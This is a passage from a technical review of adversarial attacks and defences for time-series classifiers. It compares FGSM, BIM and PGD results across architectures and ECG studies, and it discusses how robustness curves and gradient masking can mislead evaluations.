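| Network | Defence | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
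|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | none | 82.3% | 48.6% | 45.3% | 43.7% |
| InceptionTime | adversarial training | 80.7% | 57.9% | 57.7% | 53.8% |
| InceptionTime | ensemble | 83.9% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet18 | none | 80.7% | 50.0% | 49.2% | 49.5% |
| ResNet18 | adversarial training | 80.0% | 64.8% | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| ResNet18 | ensemble | 85.6% | 68.4% | 66.7% | 66.8% |

Without a defence, iterative attacks lower InceptionTime's accuracy by only 3 to 5 points more than single-step attacks do, and ResNet18's by less than one point more. The iterative attacks took 1,000 steps of 0.0005, enough to cross the whole box, but such small steps follow the slope closely and may end at the nearest peak of the loss. The random start could hardly prevent this, because it moved each value by at most 0.001, a hundredth of the budget. Han's PGD is therefore nearly the same attack as BIM.

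A change of 0.1 may also be too small for any attack to do much damage if the values in the archive's raw series are large. That would keep all the averages high and narrow the gap. The accuracies alone aren't enough to separate these explanations from real differences between the networks.

The choice of attack can change which defence scores higher, even when the average gap between attacks is small. On InceptionTime, the ensemble beats adversarial training by 5.0 points under FGSM, trails it by 3.4 under BIM and leads by 2.1 under PGD. The ensemble trains faster, taking 6.5 times as long as the undefended network, compared with 22 times for adversarial training. It is less certain that the ensemble is more robust, because Han's theoretical argument for the random alterations is partly that they disrupt the gradients an attack relies on. Such a defence can raise the measured accuracy without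 removing the adversarial examples.

### Self-supervised models

Both attacks had a much smaller effect in a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification* (Kroll, 2025) tested three self-supervised models on the 128 UCR datasets, z-normalised, with a budget of 0.1. Self-supervised models learn from unlabelled series by solving artificial tasks. TS2Vec learns to give a time step the same representation in differently cropped and masked versions of a series, Series2Vec learns how similar two series are, and TS-TCC learns by comparing altered versions of a series and predicting later steps. A support vector machine, which separates classes with as wide a margin as possible, then assigns labels from these representations.

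Besides the three usual attacks, Kroll tried two that don't use the target's gradients. One runs PGD on a substitute model and transfers the result. The other evolves a single perturbation for the whole dataset by mutating and recombining candidates and keeping those that change the most predictions. The average losses of accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Model | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Strongest attack without the target's gradients |
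|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series2Vec | 8.1 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 21.6 (evolved) |
| TS-TCC | 7.8 | 5.4 | 13.5 | 14.1 (transferred) |
| TS2Vec | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 6.1 (transferred) |

The thesis ranks the attacks from weakest to strongest as FGSM, BIM and PGD for all three models, but its table supports this order only for Series2Vec. On TS-TCC, BIM did less damage than FGSM, and on TS2Vec the three attacks did practically the same damage.

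The last column gives reason to doubt the others. An attacker with full access could also have used the transferred or evolved perturbations, since they respect the same budget. In all three cases, one of them matched or slightly beat the best gradient attack, even though the evolved attack had to use the same perturbation for every series. The gradient attacks must therefore have missed perturbations that work. Kroll suspects gradient masking in TS-TCC. The support vector machine may be another cause, because a gradient attack has to differentiate through it or target a substitute model, whose decision boundary may differ. Most of the differences in the last column are below one point, and Kroll ran each combination only once, so the doubt is more about the strength of the attacks than their exact order.

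Kroll attributes TS2Vec's small losses to the way it compares representations at several time scales. That may be right, since none of the attacks had much effect on it. But a loss of 6 points against 56 for the 2019 ResNet under BIM is not a fair measure of the difference between the two designs, because the datasets and possibly the quality of the attacks differ too.

Results on individual datasets also show that self-supervision does not bring robustness in general. On ItalyPowerDemand, PGD left TS2Vec's accuracy at 95% but lowered TS-TCC's from 93% to 86% and Series2Vec's from 93% to 76%. The 2019 ResNet lost only 4 points on the same dataset under BIM.

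### When a higher loss changes nothing

An iterative attack can raise the loss much further than FGSM without affecting the final decision. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) compared FGSM with 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.1 on standardised data. They attacked anomaly detectors, which flag unusual stretches of data instead of sorting series into classes.

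One detector, then in use for a Korean satellite, predicts the next readings and raises an alarm when the prediction error exceeds a threshold. Across ten subsystems, PGD produced errors 1.1 to 2.3 times as large as FGSM did. But FGSM had already pushed the errors over the threshold everywhere, so the detector did equally badly under both attacks. PGD did more damage than FGSM to another detector, whose F1 score on data from computer servers fell from 0.999 to 0.803 under FGSM and to 0.665 under PGD.

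PGD may do more damage than these tests measured, because Tariq and colleagues used steps of 0.1. Each step was as large as the whole budget, so the attack could not make fine adjustments.

### Larger budgets and three kinds of network

*GENADA*, from August 2026, contains the most recent direct comparison across architectures. It covers an LSTM (a recurrent network with a gated memory), PatchTST (a transformer that cuts the series into short patches) and ResCNN (a convolutional network with shortcut connections). The three datasets, each with two classes, are PowerCons (household electricity use), GunPoint (hand movements) and Strawberry (spectra of fruit purées).

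The results are fooling rates. The fooling rate is the share of test series whose prediction changes under the attack, so it estimates the margin curve at one budget, and a high value means a fragile model. In each cell below, the first number is for FGSM and the second for iFGSM (the paper's name for BIM) with 10 steps:

| Network | PowerCons | GunPoint | Strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 36.1% / 11.3% | 53.3% / 82.0% | 82.4% / 87.3% |
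| PatchTST | 38.2% / 67.4% | 87.6% / 96.9% | 62.9% / 89.3% |
| ResCNN | 38.2% / 88.7% | 6.4% / 98.9% | 22.7% / 96.9% |

The iterative attack flipped more predictions than FGSM in eight of the nine cells. The exception is the LSTM on PowerCons, where the iterative attack must have missed many perturbations that FGSM found. An iterative version of the paper's own attack, which uses a trained generator, flipped 67.4% of the predictions in that cell.

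The convolutional network has by far the largest gaps, up to 92.5 points on GunPoint. Its low fooling rates under FGSM look odd next to the 2019 results. In those results, FGSM with a budget of only 0.1 lowered the ResNet's accuracy on GunPoint from 99.3% to 31.3%, so it changed at least 68% of the predictions. In *GENADA*, FGSM changed 6.4% of the convolutional network's predictions on GunPoint with a budget between 0.3 and 0.4.

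FGSM can overshoot when the budget is large, even though a larger budget can't make a network more robust. The results fit overshooting but don't prove it, because the two networks come from different training runs. If overshooting is the reason, the 92.5-point gap is due more to the failure of a single large step than to any particular strength of iteration.

### Does the architecture matter?

When fooling rates are averaged over the three datasets in *GENADA*, the ranking of the networks depends on the attack. ResCNN seems the most robust under FGSM, with a fooling rate of 22%, against 57% for the LSTM and 63% for PatchTST. Under the iterative attack it is the least robust, at 95%, against 85% for PatchTST and 60% for the LSTM. The second ranking is better evidence because the stronger attack gives a tighter estimate of robustness, but much of the LSTM's lead comes from its result on PowerCons,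 where the iterative attack clearly failed.

Older work doesn't settle how architectures rank by vulnerability either. *ReLATE+* (2025) cites Galib and colleagues, who found recurrent networks highly susceptible, and Harford and colleagues, who found a fully convolutional network highly vulnerable.

For state-space models, the most detailed study is *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which used images fed to the models one pixel at a time. A handwritten digit became a sequence of 784 values, and a CIFAR-10 image became a sequence of 1,024 steps with three colour channels. Qi, Luo and colleagues attacked the models with 10-step PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. They did not report FGSM, so their results can't show the gap between single-step and iterative attacks, but comparing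 PGD with AutoAttack shows how much a 10-step attack can miss.

With normal training, none of the five designs had any real robustness. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, accuracy under PGD at the end of training was below 0.5% for all of them. After adversarial training with PGD, the accuracies were:

| Model | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 64.7% | 36.2% | 30.9% |
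| DSS | 64.9% | 37.3% | 31.7% |
| S5 | 53.9% | 31.5% | 28.9% |
| Mega (with attention) | 72.5% | 40.5% | 25.8% |
| Mamba | 58.7% | 36.0% | 33.1% |

Mega, which adds transformer attention to a state-space model, ranks first under PGD and last under AutoAttack. Qi and colleagues' conclusion that attention gives the highest robustness under both attacks holds for training with TRADES, where Mega reached 43.7% under PGD and 37.5% under AutoAttack, but not for the training in this table.

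On the handwritten digits, an S4 model trained the same way was 53.3% accurate on clean data, 99.9% under PGD and 0.3% under AutoAttack. A model that is more accurate under attack than on clean data has learned to recognise traces of the attack rather than to resist perturbations.

Qi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think state-space models are vulnerable. For designs whose parameters don't depend on the input, they prove a lower bound on how much a perturbation changes the output, and they argue that this bound grows with the length of the sequence. Such a bound would limit what adversarial training can achieve. However, it is proportional to the square of the perturbation's average value, so it falls to zero if upward and downward changes are equally common across inputs. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about attacks that choose a sign for each value separately.

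A ranking of the four families would need one protocol, and the existing tests differ in almost every setting:

| Source | Models | Data | Budget | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail Fawaz and colleagues | convolutional | 85 UCR datasets | 0.1 | BIM, library defaults |
| Han | convolutional | 128 UCR datasets or a subset | 0.1 | BIM and PGD, 1,000 steps |
| Kroll | self-supervised encoders with a support vector machine | 128 UCR datasets, z-normalised | 0.1 | BIM and PGD |
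| *GENADA* | recurrent, transformer, convolutional | 3 UCR datasets, normalised | 0.3 to 0.4 | iFGSM, 10 steps |
| Qi and colleagues | state-space | images read as sequences | 0.3 (digits), 0.031 (CIFAR-10) | PGD, 10 steps |

The budgets in the last row are fractions of a pixel's brightness range, so they can't be compared with the others, which are in standard deviations wherever the data are z-normalised. Of the remaining rows, only *GENADA* tests different families against the same attack, and its three two-class datasets are too few to rank the families. The results do show that some networks in all four families lose most of their accuracy to a suitable attack, and that the choice between FGSM and iteration can change the ranking as much as the choice of architecture does.

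The biggest gap in this evidence is foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on series from many fields. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of them, including TimesFM and Chronos, and found that very small perturbations could reverse a predicted trend or shift its level. They suggest that sparse designs and pretraining on several tasks may help. But they tested forecasting, which has no labels to flip, so the curve plots forecasting error.

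Their budgets are also hard to carry over to other data, because Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input instead of its standard deviation. Recording the same electricity use in watts instead of kilowatts makes the standard deviation 1,000 times larger and the variance a million times larger, so the same ε allows a perturbation 1,000 times as large relative to the signal. There seem to be no comparable tests of foundation models as classifiers yet.

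## What does the shape of a measured curve say about fragility?

Most tests of time-series classifiers use one perturbation budget, so they give a single point on each network's curve. Ma and Liang (2020), in *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG*, measured nine points on the curve of each of eight networks. The networks share one convolutional architecture and were trained on the same heart recordings, so differences between their curves come mainly from the training method.

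### One set of curves

The recordings come from a 2018 competition, the China Physiological Signal Challenge. Most last between 6 and 60 seconds, with 500 values per second on each of 12 leads (channels). Each recording is labeled as normal or as one of eight abnormalities. Ma and Liang dropped four leads that can be calculated from the others and divided each remaining lead by its largest absolute value to scale it to between −1 and 1. On a lead whose tallest peak is 1 millivolt, a budget of 0.01 allows changes of up to 10 microvolts. The test set has 450 recordings, 50 from each of the nine classes, so a network that always gives the same answer has an accuracy of 1/9, or about 0.11.

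They compared four kinds of training:

- Standard training minimises cross-entropy on clean recordings.
- Adversarial training gives equal weight to the loss on a clean recording and the loss on a copy that 20-step PGD has perturbed. The budget grows during training up to a chosen maximum.
- Noise-to-signal regularisation uses the fact that this kind of network is linear within a small region around each input, where the score of the correct class is w·x + b. The penalty increases with the sum of the absolute values of w divided by that score. The inverse of this ratio is roughly the ε that would bring the score down to zero, so the penalty pushes flipping distances up.
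- Jacobian regularisation penalises the derivatives of all the class scores with respect to all the input values.

Only adversarial training aims at a particular budget. Under 100-step PGD, the accuracies were:

| Budget ε | Standard | Adversarial, 0.01 | Adversarial, 0.05 | Adversarial, 0.1 | Noise-to-signal | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
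| 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.003 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

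*A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Liang, 2021), a follow-up paper, gives most of these figures precisely enough to convert them to numbers of recordings. For example, the standard network's 0.00 at a budget of 0.01 corresponds to 2 recordings out of 450.

### A steep start

The drop in accuracy between two budgets is the share of recordings whose flipping distance lies between them, so a steep start means that many recordings lie close to a decision boundary. The standard network classified 358 clean recordings correctly. A budget of 0.001 flipped 73 of them, and a budget of 0.003 flipped another 162. The network trained at 0.01 classified 372 clean recordings correctly and lost only 3 at 0.001.

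This reading is well established because it follows from the definition of the curve. A stronger attack would only make the measured drop larger.

By linear interpolation between the measured points, the half-accuracy budget is about 0.0023 for standard training and 0.021, nine times as large, for adversarial training at 0.01. The budget is 0.024 for noise-to-signal regularisation and 0.037 for Jacobian regularisation. On a lead with a 1-millivolt peak, a budget of 0.0023 is 2.3 microvolts.

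Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how steeply a robustness curve falls at first. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) attacked two convolutional networks that classify brain signals (EEG) by which of four movements a person is imagining. The perturbation budget was 0.005 on standardised data, about half a per cent of a standard deviation. EEGNet's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 22.8%, while ShallowConvNet's fell only from 57.7% to 42.4%. Removing half of EEGNet's weights, or storing them as 8-bit numbers, changed its accuracy under attack by less than one percentage point.

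The slope also depends on the data and the task. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, tested five architectures on Wi-Fi signals that people disturb as they move. Networks that recognise activities were highly vulnerable, but networks that identify people resisted attack.

Ma and Liang also tested single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database, a standard ECG collection. A different convolutional network with standard training had a half-accuracy budget of about 0.020 on these heartbeats, nearly nine times that for the whole recordings. They suggest that whole recordings are harder because there are fewer training examples and the labels apply to a recording instead of each beat. Length could also contribute, since a heartbeat has 187 values and even a 6-second recording on eight leads has 24,000. The comparison changes all of these at once, so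 it can't separate their effects.

A curve that falls slowly at first indicates robustness only if it starts at a high enough accuracy. When Rehman and Shafique removed 70% of EEGNet's weights, its clean accuracy dropped to 26.0%, about the chance level for four classes. Under attack it still scored 24.0%, slightly more than any other version of EEGNet in the comparison. Rehman and Shafique rightly treat the pruned network as broken rather than robust.

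Something similar happened when Ma and Liang set the noise-to-signal penalty too high. On their validation set of 45 recordings, the network's accuracy was 37.8% at every budget up to 0.01 and still 35.6% at 0.05. The network misclassified most clean recordings, yet its half-accuracy budget was about 0.097, roughly 40 times that of the standard network.

### Accuracy below chance

At a budget of 0.005, the standard ECG network classified 40 of the 450 recordings correctly, fewer than the 50 (an accuracy of about 0.11) it would get by always giving the same answer. If the perturbations had only destroyed the information in the recordings, the network would have been guessing and would have scored about 0.11 as well. Its lower score means that the attack steered predictions towards wrong classes.

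Accuracy below chance doesn't prove that the information is still there. A network whose answers are unrelated to the classes can also score below chance if its answers vary from input to input, because the adversary can search the box for an input that gets a wrong answer.

The curves of the other networks are better evidence that the altered recordings still contain what a classifier needs, and that the standard network fails to use it reliably. The network trained at 0.01 had an accuracy of 0.76 at a budget of 0.005 when PGD attacked it directly. The perturbations that fooled the standard network are within the same budget, so the network trained at 0.01 would classify most of those altered recordings correctly, unless PGD missed many perturbations that fool it.

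Classes can fail at different rates, so an average accuracy close to chance doesn't mean the classifier is guessing either. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) describes an attack that transmits interference to a Wi-Fi activity classifier. Interference with half the power of the signal reduced average accuracy to the level of random selection. Accuracy on falls dropped almost to zero, while accuracy on running dropped far less. This attack limits power instead of the L-infinity norm, but the same problem can arise with any average, so someone who runs a fall detector needs a separate curve for falls.

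### Long tails, lower starts and crossings

On the ECG data, larger training budgets raised accuracy under large attacks but lowered it on clean recordings. The network trained at 0.1 had an accuracy of 0.32 at the largest attack budget and 0.63 on clean recordings, compared with 0.01 and 0.83 for the network trained at 0.01. The curves therefore cross. By linear interpolation, the standard network is more accurate than the one trained at 0.1 only up to an attack budget of about 0.0012. Training at 0.05 overtakes training at 0.01 at about 0.014, and training at 0.1 overtakes training at 0.05 at about 0.04. The last crossing could be chance, because the two networks differ by 15 recordings at the measured budgets on either side of it.

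Ma and Liang attribute the loss of clean accuracy to large perturbations, which can push a training recording across the best possible decision boundary. The network then learns to extend the original label into a region where another label would be right.

The pattern is well documented for image classifiers. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, reports that the method's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.9% to 67.7% as the training budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255. Small training budgets may not reduce clean accuracy, as in the crystal-alignment network that Fink and colleagues fine-tuned. On the ECG recordings, training at 0.01 raised clean accuracy, but only 14 more recordings were classified correctly.

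Lower clean accuracy doesn't guarantee higher accuracy under attack, however. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests a defence for networks that recognise how a radio signal encodes its data. A second network removes noise from the signal before classification, and one setting controls the denoising. Moving the setting from 0.9 to 0.8 lowered clean accuracy from 80.4% to 53.5% and raised accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1 from 37.9% to 45.0%. At 0.7, clean accuracy fell to 37.7% and accuracy under PGD fell to 39.0%.

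On the MIT-BIH heartbeats, larger training budgets had the opposite effect from the one on whole recordings. Clean accuracy rose slightly as the training budget grew from 0.1 to 0.3, while accuracy under attack at 0.05 collapsed:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 82.7% |
| 0.2 | 91.9% | 58.7% |
| 0.3 | 93.2% | 14.5% |

The trade between clean accuracy and a long tail is therefore common, but the size of the training budget alone doesn't determine it.

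Whether a long tail is useful depends on which perturbation budgets matter. Ma and Liang consider only budgets up to 0.01, because larger perturbations are visible in their example plots. They score each network by the geometric mean of its clean accuracy and its average accuracy over that range. Noise-to-signal regularisation scores 79.7% and adversarial training at 0.05 scores 68.0%. If the range is extended to 0.1, adversarial training scores higher, with 54.2% against 47.0% for noise-to-signal regularisation.

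The long tails also look less impressive under a second attack. Ma and Liang ran 100 steps of an attack designed for ECGs, which produces smooth perturbations, on the same networks:

| Training | PGD at 0.03 | Smooth attack at 0.03 | PGD at 0.1 | Smooth attack at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.01 | 22.4% | 56.0% | 0.9% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial, 0.05 | 47.3% | 23.3% | 19.3% | 13.3% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 44.0% | 21.6% | 32.0% | 10.9% |
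| Noise-to-signal | 30.2% | 81.6% | 3.6% | 73.6% |

They conclude that the smooth attack is weaker than PGD, which is true in the first and last rows. But it is much stronger against the networks trained at 0.05 and 0.1. If the smooth attack's perturbations stay within the same L-infinity limit, as the common scale suggests, PGD missed many perturbations that work against these two networks.

The lower figure in each pair is the better estimate of robust accuracy. Using the lower figures, the network trained at 0.05 leads the one trained at 0.01 by less than one point at a budget of 0.03, down from 25 points. At the same budget, the network trained at 0.1 has a robust accuracy of at most 10.9%, no better than always predicting the same class. Its curve still has a longer tail than that of the network trained at 0.01, but most of the tail's apparent height came from the choice of attack.

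### A bend near the training budget

Ma and Liang infer from their curves that adversarial training protects a network only around the budget used in training. They describe the network trained at 0.01 as resistant up to that budget and much weaker beyond it. For the network trained at 0.05, they describe accuracy as falling slowly up to 0.05 and then sharply.

The numbers in the table don't show these bends. With training at 0.01, accuracy falls by 1.9 points per 0.001 of budget up to 0.01, and by 2.1 points per 0.001 from 0.01 to 0.03. The steepest measured stretch is just below the training budget, between 0.007 and 0.01. With training at 0.05, accuracy falls by 3.9 points per 0.01 of budget just before 0.05 and by 4.0 just after. The drops beyond the training budget look larger in the table mainly because the measured budgets are farther apart there.

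Noise-to-signal regularisation has no training budget. At every budget up to 0.01, its curve stays within four points of the curve for training at 0.01. It then also drops steeply, from 0.67 to 0.30, so a reader could not tell from the curves alone which network had trained at 0.01.

The heartbeat data are better evidence of a bend. After training at 0.1, the convolutional network lost 3.6 points per 0.01 of budget between 0.05 and 0.1, and 6.4 points per 0.01 between 0.1 and 0.2. The network with Jacobian regularisation declined at almost the same rate over both ranges, losing 4.9 and 4.8 points per 0.01. The change in slope at 0.1 therefore seems related to training at that budget.

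If the training budget determines where the curve bends, training at 0.2 should move the bend to 0.2. A network trained at 0.2 in *Improve Robustness of DNN for ECG Signal Classification* (Ma and Liang, 2020) appeared to show this under 20-step PGD, scoring 0.64, 0.57 and 0.16 at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With 100 steps, it scored 0.46, 0.06 and 0.00, so most of its protection at 0.2 worked only against the shorter attack.

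Results on image data are also inconclusive. In *Adversarial examples and where to find them*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found the change of slope described earlier with three training methods on handwritten digits. The corresponding curves in the L2 norm did not bend, which supports a link between the change of slope and the L-infinity budget used in training. The curves for colour photographs and traffic signs, where the training budgets were much smaller, had no visible bend.

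But a curve can bend without any training budget. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) tested a digit classifier that seems to have had ordinary training. Its accuracy under PGD was 93.9% at 0.05, 75.1% at 0.1, 32.5% at 0.15 and 6.0% at 0.2. This curve also steepens at around 0.1, probably because many digits flip at similar distances. The curve in the two-Gaussian example is likewise steepest at μ, which is a property of the data.

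The idea that a bend shows protection tuned to one budget is therefore an interpretation. A proper test would train the same network at several budgets, measure accuracy at closely spaced budgets around each, and check whether the bend moves with the training budget even under a strong attack.

### Random noise on the same networks

Ma and Liang also added uniform random noise, which resembles the noise of recording equipment more closely than an attack does. The table gives accuracies for ECG networks trained with a smaller Jacobian penalty than before. The number after "random" is the largest change the noise can make to any value.

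| Training | Clean | PGD at 0.05 | Random, 0.05 | Random, 0.1 | Random, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 75.1% | 69.3% | 56.7% |
| Adversarial, 0.01 | 82.7% | 6.9% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 70.0% |
| Adversarial, 0.05 | 73.1% | 39.6% | 58.7% | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 62.9% | 42.9% | 48.9% | 46.9% | 42.7% |
| Noise-to-signal | 83.3% | 14.9% | 83.3% | 82.4% | 78.2% |
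| Jacobian | 82.2% | 19.6% | 80.9% | 80.5% | 76.7% |

At a level of 0.05, the standard network kept 75.1% accuracy under random noise and none under PGD. Random noise of 0.3 left it with more than half its clean accuracy, while PGD halved that accuracy at about 0.0023. Random noise therefore has to be at least 130 times as large to halve accuracy. This is roughly consistent with the rule for linear classifiers with equal weights, where the ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs. For 24,000 inputs, the square root is 155.

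Good accuracy under an attack doesn't guarantee a good ranking under random noise either. The network trained at 0.1 ranks first under PGD at 0.05 and last under random noise of the same size. True robust accuracy at 0.05 is a lower bound on accuracy under random noise of at most 0.05, because that noise stays inside the box. But the bound is low for all these networks, and their accuracies under noise exceed it by widely different amounts.

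Under random noise, the curves of the two networks with large training budgets fall early and then, oddly, almost level off. The network trained at 0.05 loses 14 points by a noise level of 0.05, then only 3 more by 0.3. Ma and Liang suggest that adversarial training prepares a network only for the kind of noise its training attack produces. The shape would also fit a network that reacts more to the presence of noise than to its amount, perhaps because its training contrasted clean recordings with perturbed ones. Ma and Liang did not test either explanation.

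Adversarial training can also improve accuracy under random noise. On the MIT-BIH heartbeats, the convolutional network adversarially trained at 0.1 was 89.2% accurate under random noise of 0.3, compared with 74.3% for standard training and 72.5% for noise-to-signal regularisation. The effect reverses between the two ECG datasets, so it is unsafe to predict a network's noise curve from its training method.

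Robustness can also transfer between two kinds of attack in only one direction. *SCAR* (2025) tested an ECG classifier against PGD and against an attack that visibly rewrites the heartbeat into another plausible one. A network trained on PGD examples scored 90.2% against the rewriting attack, but one trained on rewritten heartbeats scored only 3.0% against PGD, compared with 4.1% for a network with no defence. A network can therefore have a high, flat curve for plausible-looking changes and still misclassify almost every input under tiny, unnatural ones.

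## When does a robustness curve mislead?

A weak attack raises measured accuracy, so even a fragile network can have a high, flat curve. A common cause is gradient masking, where a model's gradients don't help an attack even though adversarial inputs exist nearby. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, note that designers can easily build such models, on purpose or by accident, by removing the gradients, making them too small or adding noise.

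In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine image-classifier defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

### The warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five patterns that suggest gradient masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes versions of all five in a longer checklist for testing defences.

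| Pattern in the measurements | Why a good attack would not produce it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises as ε grows | The larger box contains every perturbation in the smaller one |
| A one-step attack flips more series than an iterative one | The iterative attack could start with the same step and keep the result if it works |
| An attack without gradients beats one with gradients | An attacker with full access could use the same perturbations |
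| Accuracy stays above zero at a huge ε | The box then contains series that the classifier puts in other classes |
| Random noise flips series that the gradient attack could not | Gradients should point to better directions than chance does |

Each pattern shows that the measured curve is too high somewhere. It doesn't show how large the error is, or whether the cause is gradient masking in the model or the tester's poor choice of settings.

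If the values of z-normalised series all lie between −3 and 3, an adversary with ε = 6 can turn any series into any other, so accuracy must be zero unless the classifier gives everything the same label. A similar check works at smaller budgets. The smallest perturbation that flips a correctly classified series is no larger than its L-infinity distance to the nearest series that the classifier puts in another class. A tester can calculate these distances from stored predictions without gradients, and they give an upper bound on accuracy at each budget. If the measured curve lies above this bound, the attack has missed perturbations that work.

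Attacks on real networks can fail to reduce accuracy to zero even when the budget is large enough to do so. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked image networks with a budget of 255/255, the full range from black to white. On ResNet-20, every iterative attack that used the cross-entropy loss suffered from gradient masking. One of them, BIM with momentum, left accuracy at 16% instead of zero.

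The random-noise test is informative only when the noise succeeds. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points in the box, and Carlini and colleagues at least 10,000 per input. In the Gaussian example, a 100-step series with an average of 0.05 flips at ε = 0.05. Uniform noise of up to 0.1 has twice that budget, but to flip the series it must lower the sum of the values by 5, and the sum of the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.58. The chance of success is below 10⁻¹⁷ per try, so 100,000 tries would almost certainly find nothing, even though the series is easy to flip.

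The defended image classifier in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) passes all five tests. It was 76.8% accurate under one-step PGD, 44.8% under 40-step PGD, and 70.1% on images perturbed against another network. As the budget grew from 8/255 to 64/255, accuracy under 40-step PGD fell steadily to 8.1%, and an unbounded attack reduced it to zero. Random sampling found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. Yet AutoAttack lowered accuracy at the usual budget to 39.4%, so the PGD figure was at least 5.4 points too high.

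*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes another check: one-step and iterative attacks should not give very different accuracies. The defended classifier above has a gap of 32 points, so it might fail this check if its one-step attack used the full budget. The check makes most sense for models claimed to be robust. An ordinary network can have a large gap because FGSM overshoots, so the gap on the wafer dataset is no reason to distrust the low accuracy under BIM.

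Passing every check is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy their whole checklist, and that some of the strongest known defences don't satisfy all of it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) later broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tested them with attacks adapted to each defence, and no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

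### How gradients stop helping

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) traces overestimated accuracy to three common problems: numerical instability near zero, functions without a usable derivative, and too few iterations.

Numerical instability can come from a saturated loss. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

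(1 − p) × (gradient of the wrong class's score − gradient of the correct class's score),

where p is the probability of the correct class. If the correct class's score leads by m, then 1 − p is roughly e^(−m), which is 0.007 for a lead of 5 and 0.000000015 for a lead of 18. In exact arithmetic this would not hurt FGSM, which uses only the signs. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, p rounds to exactly 1 at a lead of about 18. The correct class's part of the gradient then disappears, and the attack follows only the other part. At leads above about 104, the probability of the wrong class rounds to zero as well, and neither FGSM nor BIM moves at all.

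Multiplying every class score by 100 would make the top class's lead over the runner-up 100 times as large, which could make the measured robustness curve rise sharply. The true curve would stay the same, because the prediction for every possible input would not change. Attacking the lead itself, instead of the cross-entropy loss, avoids the problem.

Long recurrences can also make gradients vanish. Athalye and colleagues describe this for defences that run a network repeatedly, effectively making it one very deep network. A recurrent network that reads a long series is similar, because the gradient for an early value is multiplied by one factor for each later step. If each factor is 0.9, the gradient at the first of 144 values is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ times the gradient at the last. FGSM still works because it uses only the gradient's sign. If each factor is 0.4, the gradient at the first 30 or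 so values is so small that it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and FGSM leaves those values unchanged.

A vanishing gradient can be accurate, since a network that retains no information from the start of a series may be insensitive to changes there. The gradient misleads only if a larger change would affect the output, for example by reopening a memory gate that the current values keep closed.

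Some time-series classifiers have no useful gradient. A nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping changes its answer abruptly, when a different training series becomes the closest. Random-kernel methods slide thousands of random filters along the series and pass summaries of the responses to a simple classifier. One such summary is the share of time steps with a positive response. A tiny change to the input usually leaves every response on the same side of zero, so this share doesn't change and its gradient is zero. If a classifier used only such features, FGSM would leave the input unchanged, because it adds ε times the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero. The measured curve would then stay at clean accuracy for any budget.

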